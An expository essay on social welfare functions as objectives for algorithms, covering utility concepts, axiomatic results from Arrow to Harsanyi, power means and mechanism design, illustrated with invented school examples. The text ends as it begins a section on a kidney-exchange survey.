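# Social welfare functions as objectives for algorithms, and the difficulty of inferring welfare from behaviour

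## What a social welfare function is and what an algorithm needs to maximise one

A social welfare function is a rule that scores or ranks outcomes by how well off each person is in them. The idea comes from welfare economics, which judges policies by their effects on people, and the term dates from a 1938 article by the American economist Abram Bergson. Economists have mostly used social welfare functions to argue about taxes, prices and public spending. Programmers now have a use for them too, because software that allocates school places, loans and positions in a news feed needs something to maximise.

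Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, use the example of a school that can fund extra help for some pupils, but not all, to prepare for an exit exam they must pass to graduate. The school trains a model on the records of pupils who had the help in earlier years, uses it to predict who will pass if helped, and gives the places to the pupils with the highest predicted chance of passing.

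Suppose three pupils want the one remaining place. The figures below are invented. A pass is worth some number of points to each pupil and a fail is worth nothing, so the last column is the rise in the chance of passing multiplied by the points a pass is worth to that pupil.

| Pupil | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help | Worth of a pass to the pupil | Expected gain from help |
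|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.60 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Cleo | 0.20 | 0.50 | 10 | 3.0 |

The school's model picks Ada, who would almost certainly pass anyway. A model that predicted the rise in the chance of passing would pick Ben. But Cleo gains the most, because her job offer depends on the certificate, while Ben will probably get his apprenticeship without it.

The school can see only part of this table. Its files hold grades, attendance and the exam results of past participants. Each pupil either had the help or didn't, so no file shows both chances for the same person (Rosenfeld and Xu set such causal questions aside as a separate difficulty). The files also don't record how much a pass is worth to anybody.

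A standard classifier instead learns to maximise accuracy, the share of pupils whose result it predicts correctly, so a correct prediction about Ada counts as much as one about Cleo. Rosenfeld and Xu interpret accuracy as a welfare function in which people want correct predictions. Ten times as much data of the same kind might well raise accuracy, but the column for the worth of a pass would still be blank.

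### What a utility is

The points in the table are utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person, but the word has at least three senses. In the choice sense, one outcome has a higher utility than another if the person would choose it over the other. In the satisfaction sense, it is higher if the person feels or reports more contentment with it. In the well-being sense, it is higher if the person's life goes better, whatever they choose or feel.

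These meanings of utility can differ even for a single choice. A pupil who skips revision to play football has shown a higher choice utility for football, and she may truthfully say that she is happy. Neither fact settles whether skipping was good for her, and she may answer that question differently at twenty-five. Fleurbaey (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, points out that the same algebra works equally well for resources, opportunities or capabilities (what a person is able to do and be). Because the algebra doesn't determine what is being measured, a designer has to decide that separately.

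Utilities also differ in how much information they carry. Say Cleo's utilities are 0 for a fail, 10 for a pass and 12 for a pass with distinction. If they are ordinal, only the order counts, and 0, 1 and 100 would describe her equally well. If they are cardinal, the sizes of the steps count too, so going from a pass to a distinction matters a fifth as much to her as going from a fail to a pass. Multiplying all three numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, preserves this ratio, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day warmed up more.

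### From many utilities to one score

Bergson and, after him, Paul Samuelson wrote social welfare as W(U₁(s), …, Uₙ(s)). Here s is a state of society (in the school's case, a decision about who gets the place), U₁(s) is person 1's utility in that state, and W combines everyone's utilities into one score. Bossert, in an introduction to the theory of social choice, calls an evaluation welfarist when its ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's levels of well-being in each. Under such an evaluation, whether Ben fell behind through idleness or illness would matter only to the extent that it changed somebody's utility.

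The next table gives each pupil's expected utility under each decision, with three ways to combine them.

| Place goes to | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 43.2 | 2.0 |
| Cleo | 7.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 1.0 |

The sum is utilitarian welfare, and the average ranks the decisions the same way if the number of people is fixed. The product is Nash welfare. Maximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, so it depends only on the last column. The place goes to Cleo under utilitarian welfare and to Ben under the other two rules. Rosenfeld and Xu list further options, such as the average minus a penalty for the variance between people.

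Approving only Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, does not avoid the choice of W. Every move from one row of the table to another makes somebody worse off, so the test does not rank any of the rows. Fleurbaey notes that this is normal, since most public policies hurt some group for the benefit of another. The test is still useful in some cases. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that pupils who win places may decide not to take part, and if Cleo gets the place and never turns up, passing it to Ben is a Pareto improvement.

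Kenneth Arrow, in 1951, gave the name "social welfare function" to something else. Arrow's rule takes a ranking of the alternatives from each person and returns a ranking for society, with no utilities at either end. At the school, Ada ranks the decision that favours her first and is indifferent between the other two, and Ben and Cleo do the same for themselves. A rule that treats all pupils alike and all decisions alike can only call this a tie, because the rankings hold no trace of who gains more. (Arrow's theorem, that no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions once there are more than two alternatives, is about rules of this type.)

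In 1970 Amartya Sen widened Arrow's framework to take utilities as inputs while still producing a ranking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls Sen's version a social welfare *functional*. However, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* follows a standard graduate textbook in using the same term for a rule that starts from rankings, so it is safer to check a rule's inputs and output than to rely on its name. Fleurbaey writes that Bergson and Samuelson wanted to construct the U's from people's preference orderings alone, using principles of fairness to make them comparable, but that they never said precisely which principles.

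### Comparing one person with another

All three scores in the table put Ada's, Ben's and Cleo's points on one scale, which assumes interpersonal comparability, meaning that one person's utility levels or gains can be measured against another's. Tripling all of Ben's utilities changes nothing about his own choices, since he ranks everything as before and the differences between his utilities keep their proportions. But his gain from the help becomes 6 against Cleo's 3, so maximising the utilitarian sum now means giving him the place.

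If we instead add 10 to each of Ben's utilities without rescaling them, the gains are the same as at the start, so the sum still favours Cleo. But Ben is no longer near the bottom, so maximin switches from Ben to Cleo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice states that, in general, utilitarianism needs gains to be comparable between people, while maximin needs levels to be comparable. A rule that counts how many people fall below a poverty line needs only a zero point that means the same for everyone.

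Whether comparing utility between people makes sense depends on what the designer means by utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such comparisons are hardest to justify for felt satisfaction, which each person can observe directly only in themselves. For the satisfaction of desires, one method is to assign the same utility to everyone's best outcome, and likewise to everyone's worst. A person content with cheap food and a person whom only caviar will satisfy then have the same utility once each has what they like, and it is not obvious that this is fair. Comparing resources or basic abilities raises less of a moral problem.

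### The weighted formula

For algorithms, Rosenfeld and Xu use a form of social welfare that adapts the average:

welfare(π; w) = E[ w(x) · u(x, y; π) ]

The policy π is the rule that decides which pupils get help. The variable x is what the school has on file about a pupil, such as grades, attendance and perhaps family income. The label y is the fact the model is meant to predict, here whether the pupil passes with help. The pupil's utility under the policy is u(x, y; π), and E is the average over the population from which the school draws its pupils. The welfare weight w(x) multiplies each pupil's utility before the average is taken.

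Somebody has to pick the weights, and economists call them the planner. The planner may be a government, a head teacher or the company that runs a platform, and in much of the theory it is an imaginary figure representing society's preferences. Equal weights of 1 give the utilitarian average, which is 4.4 if Cleo gets the place and about 4.1 if Ben does. Suppose the planner doubles the weight on pupils from poor families, and Ben is the only one of the three from such a family. The average becomes roughly 4.7 if Cleo gets the place and 5.1 if Ben does, so Ben gets it, even though no pupil's utility has changed. Rosenfeld and Xu stress that equal weights are a value judgement as well, since they count each person in proportion to that person's utility.

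Weights that depend only on the school's records cannot reproduce maximin, because which pupil is worst off can depend on the policy. Rosenfeld and Xu allow for this by letting the weights also depend on utilities when the planner knows them.

The planner usually does not know these values, and asking for them is risky because people may exaggerate. Suppose the school asked pupils to rate the worth of a pass from 0 to 10 and gave the place to whoever had the largest expected gain. Ben would benefit from writing 10, because his apparent gain would then be 4 against Cleo's 3. A rule that maps people's reports or data to decisions, and sometimes to payments, is called a mechanism, and much of the economics of mechanisms is a search for rules under which people do best by reporting honestly. Pupils can also respond to a rule without lying. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that when places are few, applicants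 compete to look qualified, which raises the standard needed to get in.

### Utilities from words and deeds

Two obvious sources of information about a person's utilities are stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked, as on the school's 0-to-10 form. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person did. For example, Cleo gave up a paid shift to come to revision, so she presumably preferred revision. Economists have long favoured revealed preferences over stated ones. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that Samuelson's strict standard for a meaningful concept left the profession without an accepted language for utility information richer than ordinary revealed preference supplies.

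With either source, it matters whether the data identify the quantity being estimated, meaning that an unlimited supply of data of that kind would fix its value. If they do not, collecting more does not help. A thousand afternoons on which Ben and Cleo both choose revision would establish that each prefers it to the alternative, but not which of them cares more.

Choices that vary from day to day carry more information, provided the analyst has a model of the variation. The usual one is the logit choice model. The chance that a person chooses option x over option y is

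P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(x) − u(y))))

where x and y are now two options, and no longer a pupil's file and exam result. Let x be a revision session and y a paid shift, with u(x) − u(y) = 1 and b = 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Cleo goes to revision on about 73 afternoons in a hundred.

*Binary choice*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, derives the formula using commuters who choose between car and transit. Each option has a utility plus a random part that the analyst cannot see, and the person takes the option with the higher total. If the random parts follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the difference between them follows the logistic curve above. The number b is larger when the random parts are smaller. As b approaches zero, the choice becomes as random as a coin toss,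 and as b grows without limit, the person always picks the option with the higher utility.

Daniel McFadden turned this into a practical method in the 1970s and, according to the Nobel Prize's *Daniel L. McFadden*, used it to help predict how many people would ride public transport. In Access Magazine, he credits earlier work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. For pairwise comparisons, such as a rater's choice between two chatbot answers, the same formula is called Bradley-Terry.

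The model also shows how identification can fail. Doubling b to 2 and halving the utility difference to 0.5 gives the same chance, 0.73. Attendance records can determine only the product of b and the difference, not each separately, so analysts set b to 1 by convention. EPFL's *Multinomial logit* warns here that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". *Static Discrete Choice Models* shows that the problem arises whatever distribution the random parts of utility have, not just with the logistic curve. Adding a constant to every option's utility, or multiplying all utilities, including their random parts, by a positive number, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Those same two operations changed whether Ben or Cleo got the place.

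### Two tasks for the designer

A designer who wants an algorithm to maximise welfare therefore has to choose the function, including its weights, and find the utilities that go into it. The designer cannot use the school's files to decide between the sum and the minimum, though arguments and opinion surveys may help. Finding the utilities is an empirical job, and its difficulty depends on the function. A planner who adds up utilities must compare Ben's gain with Cleo's, while one who follows maximin must work out which of them is worse off. The economist Kevin Roberts is fairly hopeful about this. He says there are methods for estimating richer utility information if it is only unavailable in practice and could exist in theory.

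## Arguments from axioms for one welfare function over another

Economists have mostly argued for one welfare function over another by stating axioms, general conditions that a good rule should meet, and proving which rules meet all of them. Which rules qualify depends heavily on what the planner is allowed to compare between people. An example with two pupils, Dina and Eli, who share a tutor, illustrates most of the results. Their school must pick one of three timetables, with these invented utilities.

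| Timetable | Dina | Eli | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 21 | 3.5 |

Utilitarian welfare favours A, Nash welfare favours C and maximin favours B.

### When only rankings are known

Suppose the school knows only how each pupil ranks the timetables. This is the setting of Arrow's theorem. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives its four conditions:

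- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever rankings people hold.
- Independence: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences society always follows.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for instance, fails unrestricted domain. If one voter ranks the options x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so the options form a cycle and can't be ranked.

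A two-person case shows why the problem arises. Suppose the rule takes utilities as input but uses only each person's ordering of them. Dina prefers A to C, with utilities of 9 and 6, and Eli prefers C to A, with utilities of 3.5 and 1. Changing Dina's utilities for A and C to 100 and 99, and Eli's to 0 and 1,000, would not affect the result. The rule must therefore treat every conflict between them the same way, so if it favours one of them in one conflict, it must favour that person in all of them. Nor can it treat every conflict as a tie, because (9, 1) would then tie with both (6, 3.5) and (5, 3). Those two would then have to tie with each other, although both pupils prefer (6, 3.5).

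Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities, in which the sizes of the steps count, don't solve this as long as the planner compares nothing between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, show why. Ranking two options uses only two numbers from each person, and multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, subtracting 1 from Eli's utilities and multiplying by 400 turns his 1 and 3.5 back into 0 and 1,000. The relative size of his steps can be seen only by comparing with a third option, which the planner may not consider under independence.

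### What comparisons between people make possible

In Sen's framework, the theorist specifies which comparisons of utility are meaningful by listing the changes of scale that must not affect a rule's ranking of outcomes. If we can compare two pupils' gains in utility but not their levels, the ranking must stay the same when we add one constant to Dina's utilities and a different constant to Eli's, or multiply both pupils' utilities by the same positive number.

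Most of the results share a starting point, which Blackorby and Bossert credit to work in the 1970s by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers and by Peter Hammond. The rule must handle every possible set of utilities, treat two options as equally good if everyone is equally well off in both, and rank any two options using only the utilities in those two. With at least three options, these conditions reduce the rule to a single ranking of lists of utilities, so the timetables affect the ranking only through the numbers in the table.

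Theorists then add some of the following conditions. Anonymity means that swapping people's names makes no difference to the ranking. Weak Pareto means that an option is better if everyone is better off, and strong Pareto that it is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Continuity rules out jumps in the ranking when utilities change slightly. Separability means that people who are equally well off in both options don't affect how the two rank. Minimal equity means that, in at least one case, the rule allows a loss to a better-off person for a gain to someone who remains worse off.

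| Comparable between people | Further conditions | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weak Pareto, continuity | Dictatorship |
| Gains | Weak Pareto, no dictator | A weighted sum, or the plain sum if anonymity holds too |
| Levels | Weak Pareto, anonymity, continuity | The utility at one fixed rank, such as the lowest |
| Levels | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
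| Gains and levels | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | The sum, with some freedom over ties, or leximin |
| Gains and levels | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity | The sum |
| Ratios | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity | The sum of utilities raised to one positive power, with a separate weight for negative utilities |

The results that use separability need at least three people. Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If the worst-off are equally well off in two options, it compares the next worst-off, and so on. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved both the result for gains and the result for leximin from levels alone in 1977. Under the gains result, the planner may still break ties between equal sums on other grounds. Kevin Roberts and Gevers worked out which rules are possible when only levels can be compared. Adding the condition that the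 worse-off count for at least as much as the better-off leaves only maximin.

A two-person example shows how comparing only gains leads to the sum. Suppose a rule ranks (9, 1) above (5, 5), which has the same total. Subtracting 4 from every utility of the first person and adding 4 to every utility of the second leaves all gains unchanged, so the rule must also rank (5, 5) above (1, 9). But then (9, 1) ranks above (1, 9), which breaks anonymity. Ranking (5, 5) above (9, 1) leads to the same contradiction, so the two must tie. When only levels are comparable, by contrast, the planner can't weigh Dina's loss of 3 in moving from A to C against Eli's gain of 2.5, because the sizes of gains and losses have no meaning. The planner can use only the ranking of utility levels.

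A ranking of gains is not quite enough to determine which option has the larger sum, though. If Dina would gain more from a change than either Eli or a third pupil would lose, her gain may still be smaller than their combined losses. Roberts proves that if the planner may use only the ranking of gains within the two options at hand, the one rule left gives equal weight to two people and none to anybody else, which for a large school is little better than dictatorship. To add up everyone's gains, the planner has to measure them against gains in other options.

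A planner who can compare both gains and levels of utility across people still has limited room to care about inequality. Roberts gives the example of a rule that treats (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. It must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equally good as (10, 10), since only the scale of the departures from equality has changed. A planner who tolerates small inequalities but grows more worried as they widen needs utilities with a meaningful zero, or some other external standard.

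### Changing one person's units

Now multiply Eli's utilities by 4, which, like tripling Ben's, changes none of his choices.

| Timetable | Dina | Eli | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| B | 4.5 | 18 | 22.5 | 81 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 20 | 84 | 6 |

The sum now favours B and maximin favours C. Nash welfare still favours C, because the change multiplies every product by 4. The sum and maximin therefore depend on the exchange rate between Dina's points and Eli's, while a planner using Nash welfare needs no common unit.

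However, Nash welfare needs a zero point for each person's utility. If we add 10 to Eli's original utilities, the products become 99, 65.25 and 81, so the choice moves to A, whereas the sum favours A with or without the change. In bargaining theory, where the product comes from, the natural zero is what each side gets if there is no deal. A school might use what each pupil would get without a tutor, but someone has to argue for that choice, because records of which options people prefer do not reveal the zero.

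Tsui and Weymark (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, derive Nash welfare from axioms. They assume that all utilities are positive and that the ranking must not change when each person's utilities are multiplied by a different positive number. If the ranking must also satisfy continuity and strong Pareto, the only possible rules multiply everyone's utilities together, each raised to its own positive power. Anonymity makes the powers equal, which gives Nash welfare. If utilities may also be negative, the same conditions, with weak Pareto in place of strong Pareto, allow only dictatorship. Nebel (2023) gives a simpler proof of this second result in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*. So Nash welfare avoids Arrow's problem only where everyone's utility is above an agreed zero.

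Planners who can't defend an exact exchange rate can sometimes manage with a rough one. Let one of Eli's original points be worth k of Dina's. The sum favours A if k is below 1.2, C if it is between 1.2 and 1.5, and B if it is above 1.5. A planner who is sure only that k lies between 0.5 and 1.1 can therefore choose A. Sen called this partial comparability. In his example, which Roberts repeats, we can accept that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without knowing the exact rates.

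Another popular fix is the rescaling mentioned earlier, with everyone's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. Timetable C then totals 1.05 and the other two total 1 each, so C wins. But if we delete B, a losing option, A and C tie, because each is now one pupil's best and the other's worst. The rescaling therefore violates independence. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) write that before the theory can start, an observer has to select comparable utilities on which others may not agree. The theory can then help show which value judgements are compatible, but it can't select the utilities.

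### Power means and the aversion to inequality

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the power means. For n people with positive utilities,

M_p = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the nth root of the product, which ranks options the same way as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. Lower values of p mean a stronger aversion to inequality. With the original units, the timetables score as follows.

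| p | A (9, 1) | B (4.5, 4.5) | C (6, 3.5) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.75 | A |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.67 | C |
| 0 (product) | 3.00 | 4.50 | 4.58 | C |
| −1 | 1.80 | 4.50 | 4.42 | B |
| Minus infinity (lowest) | 1.00 | 4.50 | 3.50 | B |

The usual argument for keeping p at 1 or below is the Pigou-Dalton principle, which says that a transfer of utility must not make things worse if it leaves the total unchanged and brings people closer to the average. Going from (9, 1) to (7, 3) is such a transfer. The average stays at 5, so utilitarian welfare does not change, and every power mean with p below 1 rises. With p = 2 the score would fall from 6.4 to 5.4, so the principle excludes p = 2. The principle does not help choose between A, B and C, because their totals differ. The axioms narrow the range of p, but the planner must still choose a value within it,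 perhaps by studying people's judgements about who should get what.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) applies this family to machine learning, where utilities usually belong to groups of users rather than individuals, and each group's utility is an average over its members. Cousins starts with five standard axioms. The score must rise when anyone's utility rises (he relaxes this for utilities of zero), it must not depend on names, it must be continuous and separable, and multiplying everyone's utility by the same number must not change the ranking. A theorem by Debreu and Gorman implies that the ranking is then given by a sum of logarithms or powers of the utilities. Cousins adds two more axioms, that multiplying all utilities by a number multiplies the score by that number, and that the score is 1 if everyone has utility 1. Only the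 power means satisfy all seven axioms, and the Pigou-Dalton principle limits p to 1 or less.

Cousins concludes that power means are effectively the only reasonable family of welfare functions. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up an axiom. For example, the average minus the variance, a rule of a kind that Rosenfeld and Xu list among a planner's options, violates strong Pareto. It gives (1, 1) a score of 1 and (1, 5) a score of −1, so the score drops even though one person gains and nobody loses. Separability is easier to doubt than strong Pareto, because a planner who cares about how Eli stands relative to his classmates has a reason to let their utilities affect the ranking even when the decision doesn't change those utilities.

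Engineers generally train machine learning models by minimising a loss, such as the error rate, rather than maximising a utility, so Cousins defines "malfare", a score for overall harm. The axioms are the same except that the Pigou-Dalton condition is reversed, which requires p to be at least 1. Harm concentrated on one group then counts for at least as much as the same total harm spread evenly.

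A designer who converts losses into utilities, for instance by using accuracy instead of error, has made part of the decision before choosing p, because the conversion can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose one classifier makes errors on 10% of one group and 30% of another, while a second makes errors on 21% of each. Malfare with p = 2 is 22.4% for the unequal classifier and 21% for the equal one, so the equal one ranks higher. Nash welfare applied to accuracy ranks the unequal one higher, since 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62. Cousins shows that, apart from the average and the worst-group rule, minimising malfare is not in general the same as maximising any welfare function of accuracy.

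A statistical argument also supports malfare. With m examples from each of g groups and losses between 0 and r, Cousins proves that the estimated malfare is within r√(ln(2g/δ)/(2m)) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, for any p ≥ 1. For two groups with 1,000 examples each and losses between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.047 with 95% confidence. No such guarantee covers the product of utilities. If two groups' true utilities are 1 and 0.0001, the square root of their product is 0.01. Estimating the smaller utility as 0.01 raises the square root to 0.1, so an error of about 0.01 in one utility produces an error of 0.09 in the square root.

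### Harsanyi's argument from risk

The arguments so far don't involve uncertainty, but in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for the sum from how people and planners should treat risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the assumptions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. The options now include lotteries, which give each outcome some probability.

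- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that we can attach a number to each outcome, called its von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, such that the better lottery for that person is always the one with the higher expected number.
- The planner's ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- A lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

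It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, with positive weights.

Under the Pareto assumption, the planner must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, so the planner's score can depend only on the list of people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person values the toss at the midpoint of their own two utilities, and the planner values it at the midpoint of the two scores. The score of the midpoint list must therefore be the midpoint of the scores, and a similar equation holds for every other probability. The only functions that satisfy all these equations are weighted sums of the utilities plus a constant.

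Nash welfare fails the test. A coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is worth 5 to each pupil, so both prefer it to a certain 4.9. But each outcome of the toss has a product of 9, while (4.9, 4.9) has a product of about 24, so a planner who maximises the expected product would choose the certain 4.9.

The planner could instead multiply the expected utilities, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. That satisfies the Pareto assumption, but it rates the toss above both of its possible outcomes, which violates the expected utility axioms. Some people think a planner should rate the toss higher, because a fair toss gives each pupil a chance. Peter Diamond raised an objection of this sort in 1967, and Greaves cites him among those who doubt that a ranking of what is good overall should have to satisfy the axioms. Others reject the Pareto assumption for lotteries. Philippe Mongin and d'Aspremont argue that a planner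 should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs, which also affect how they rank gambles.

Sen's objection applies even if all the assumptions hold. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are numbers built to represent rankings of lotteries, and they need not measure well-being. Suppose well-being has a scale of its own, and Eli is indifferent between 36 units for certain and a fair coin toss between 0 and 144. The square roots of these amounts, 6, 0 and 12, correctly represent his attitude to risk, because 6 is the average of 0 and 12. If everyone is like Eli, then adding up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities means adding up square roots of well-being. This gives the power-mean ranking with p = 0.5, which favours the worse-off and so isn't utilitarian. Sen wrote that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". John Weymark, who surveyed the debate in 1991, added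 that even writing social welfare as a sum is a matter of convenience, because other numbers would represent the same rankings without social welfare being their sum.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by granting Sen his independent scale of well-being. They assume that a classical utilitarian, who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, can extend this ranking to lotteries while keeping Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities then gives the same ranking of riskless outcomes. If outcomes vary enough and the utilities are continuous, the two sums can rank all outcomes the same way only if each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is their well-being multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The utilities can't be square roots of well-being, for example,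 because total well-being ranks (100, 0) above (36, 36), by 100 to 72, while the sum of square roots ranks it below, by 10 to 12. So anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

The reply depends on the assumption about lotteries, which a utilitarian can reject. Eli would take 36 units for certain over a fair coin toss between 0 and 100, but a utilitarian who maximises expected total well-being would give him the toss because it is worth 50 on average. This overrides Eli's caution and so violates the Pareto assumption. Sen and Harsanyi's original disagreement was close to the question of whether that is wrong.

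Greaves calls Harsanyi's dispute with Sen "a semantic storm in a teacup". In her view, words such as "well-being" had no settled meaning before decision theory that would fix whether one improvement was exactly twice another. Harsanyi proposed a way to settle this and then showed that utilitarianism follows. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) considers another defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark concedes that it rests on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds it inadequate on normative grounds.

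The weights are less disputed. Each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern scale comes from that person's ranking alone, so the theorem can't show how many of Dina's points equal one of Eli's. Greaves accepts this criticism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin say their own result doesn't give equal weights either. An algorithm designer who estimates utilities from people's choices between gambles would therefore still need to get the exchange rate k from another source.

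Another of Harsanyi's arguments imposes impartiality from the start. In it, a person chooses a timetable with an equal chance of being Dina or Eli. If they maximise expected utility, they pick A, where the average is 5. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own position, but he had them judge each option by its worst case, which leads to B. This turns the ethical disagreement into one about how cautious to be under risk, and Rawls's answer departs a long way from standard decision theory.

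### Money as the common unit

Mechanism design usually adopts the sum without deriving it from axioms. The designer measures an option's worth to each person by willingness to pay, the most money the person would give up to have it, and adds up the amounts. Summing is also customary in other fields. According to *Designing Products and Services for Consumer Welfare*, the marketing literature advised public bodies to design services much as firms do, but with the sum of benefits to society in place of profit. The paper compares six welfare functions and notes that none dominates the rest.

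Money gives the designer a common unit and allows payments that help get people to report their preferences honestly. Without payments, honest reporting is hard to secure. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule can select any of three or more outcomes and people may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship ensures that nobody ever gains by misreporting.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism avoids this by charging people for the effect they have on others. It assumes that a person's benefit is the outcome's value to them in money, minus what they pay. If the values in the first table are in pounds, timetable A is worth £9 to Dina and £1 to Eli.

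1. Each pupil reports what every timetable is worth to them.
2. The school picks the timetable with the highest total, which is A at £10.
3. For each pupil, the school works out how well the others could have done if that pupil had not been there. Without Dina it would have picked B, worth £4.50 to Eli. Without Eli it would have picked A, worth £9 to Dina.
4. Each pupil pays that amount minus what the others get from the timetable the school actually picked. Dina pays £4.50 − £1 = £3.50, and Eli pays £9 − £9 = £0.

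Eli comes out £1 ahead, and exaggerating the value of B or C would leave him worse off. If he claimed that B was worth £10 to him, the school would pick B, but he would pay £9 − £4.50 = £4.50 for something really worth £4.50 to him and gain nothing. If he exaggerated the value of C enough to get it, he would pay £3 for something worth £3.50 and gain only 50p. Dina gains nothing by understating the value of A, because her payment depends only on Eli's report as long as the school still picks A.

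The same reasoning works for any number of people. Each person ends up with their own value, plus the values that the others report, minus an amount that their own report can't change. The school maximises the sum of the first two parts when the person reports honestly, so they can't do better by lying. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if people may hold any values over three or more outcomes, payments can make honesty the best choice in this way only when the rule maximises a weighted sum, to which the designer may add fixed bonuses for particular outcomes. A designer who wants maximin or Nash welfare therefore can't simply replace the sum with it and expect payments to keep people honest.

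One objection is that willingness to pay depends on what people can afford. Suppose two families bid for the last place in a tutoring scheme.

| Family | Worth of the place in points | Worth of £1 in points | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 5 | 0.01 | £500 |
| Poor | 10 | 0.20 | £50 |

When there is only one place, the mechanism amounts to an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The rich family gets the place for £50, although the poor family would benefit twice as much. A family's willingness to pay is its gain in points divided by the number of points a pound is worth to it, so adding up pounds is the same as adding up points with a welfare weight of 100 on the rich family and 5 on the poor one. A school that runs this auction therefore gives the rich family's gain 20 times the weight, even if it would never choose that weighting explicitly.

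Roberts describes a more careful money measure, money-metric utility, which is the income that would make a person as well off in a fixed benchmark situation as they actually are. The planner can use these figures to calculate any welfare function, including ones more averse to inequality than the plain sum. But the planner still has to assume that people with the same figure are equally well off, and Roberts calls the link between income and utility a matter of conjecture.

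Economists usually defend willingness to pay by separating the total gain from how it is shared. They would give the place to whoever will pay most and have the government redistribute through taxes. In the example, this works well in theory. If the rich family gets the place and gives £200 to the poor family, the rich family is still 3 points ahead, and the poor family gains 40 points instead of the 10 it would get from the place. Both families prefer this to giving the poor family the place and no money.

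However, the defence holds only if someone makes the transfer. A school or a platform can't levy income tax. A government can, but the tax may discourage work, and the government rarely knows who lost which auction. If the school instead passed the winner's £50 to the poor family, that would compensate them exactly, since the place is worth £50 to them, but a family that expected the money would no longer bid honestly. They could bid £400 and, if the rich family still won, collect £400.

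## Surveys and past decisions as evidence of which welfare function people want

The axioms allow a range of welfare functions and do little to determine the welfare weights. Some researchers have tried to settle these choices with data, either by asking people about who should get what or by working out which function would explain past decisions.

### A survey about who should get a kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors. Software picks the swaps, and in most exchanges a committee sets weights that favour some patients over others. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to get such weights from the public instead in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

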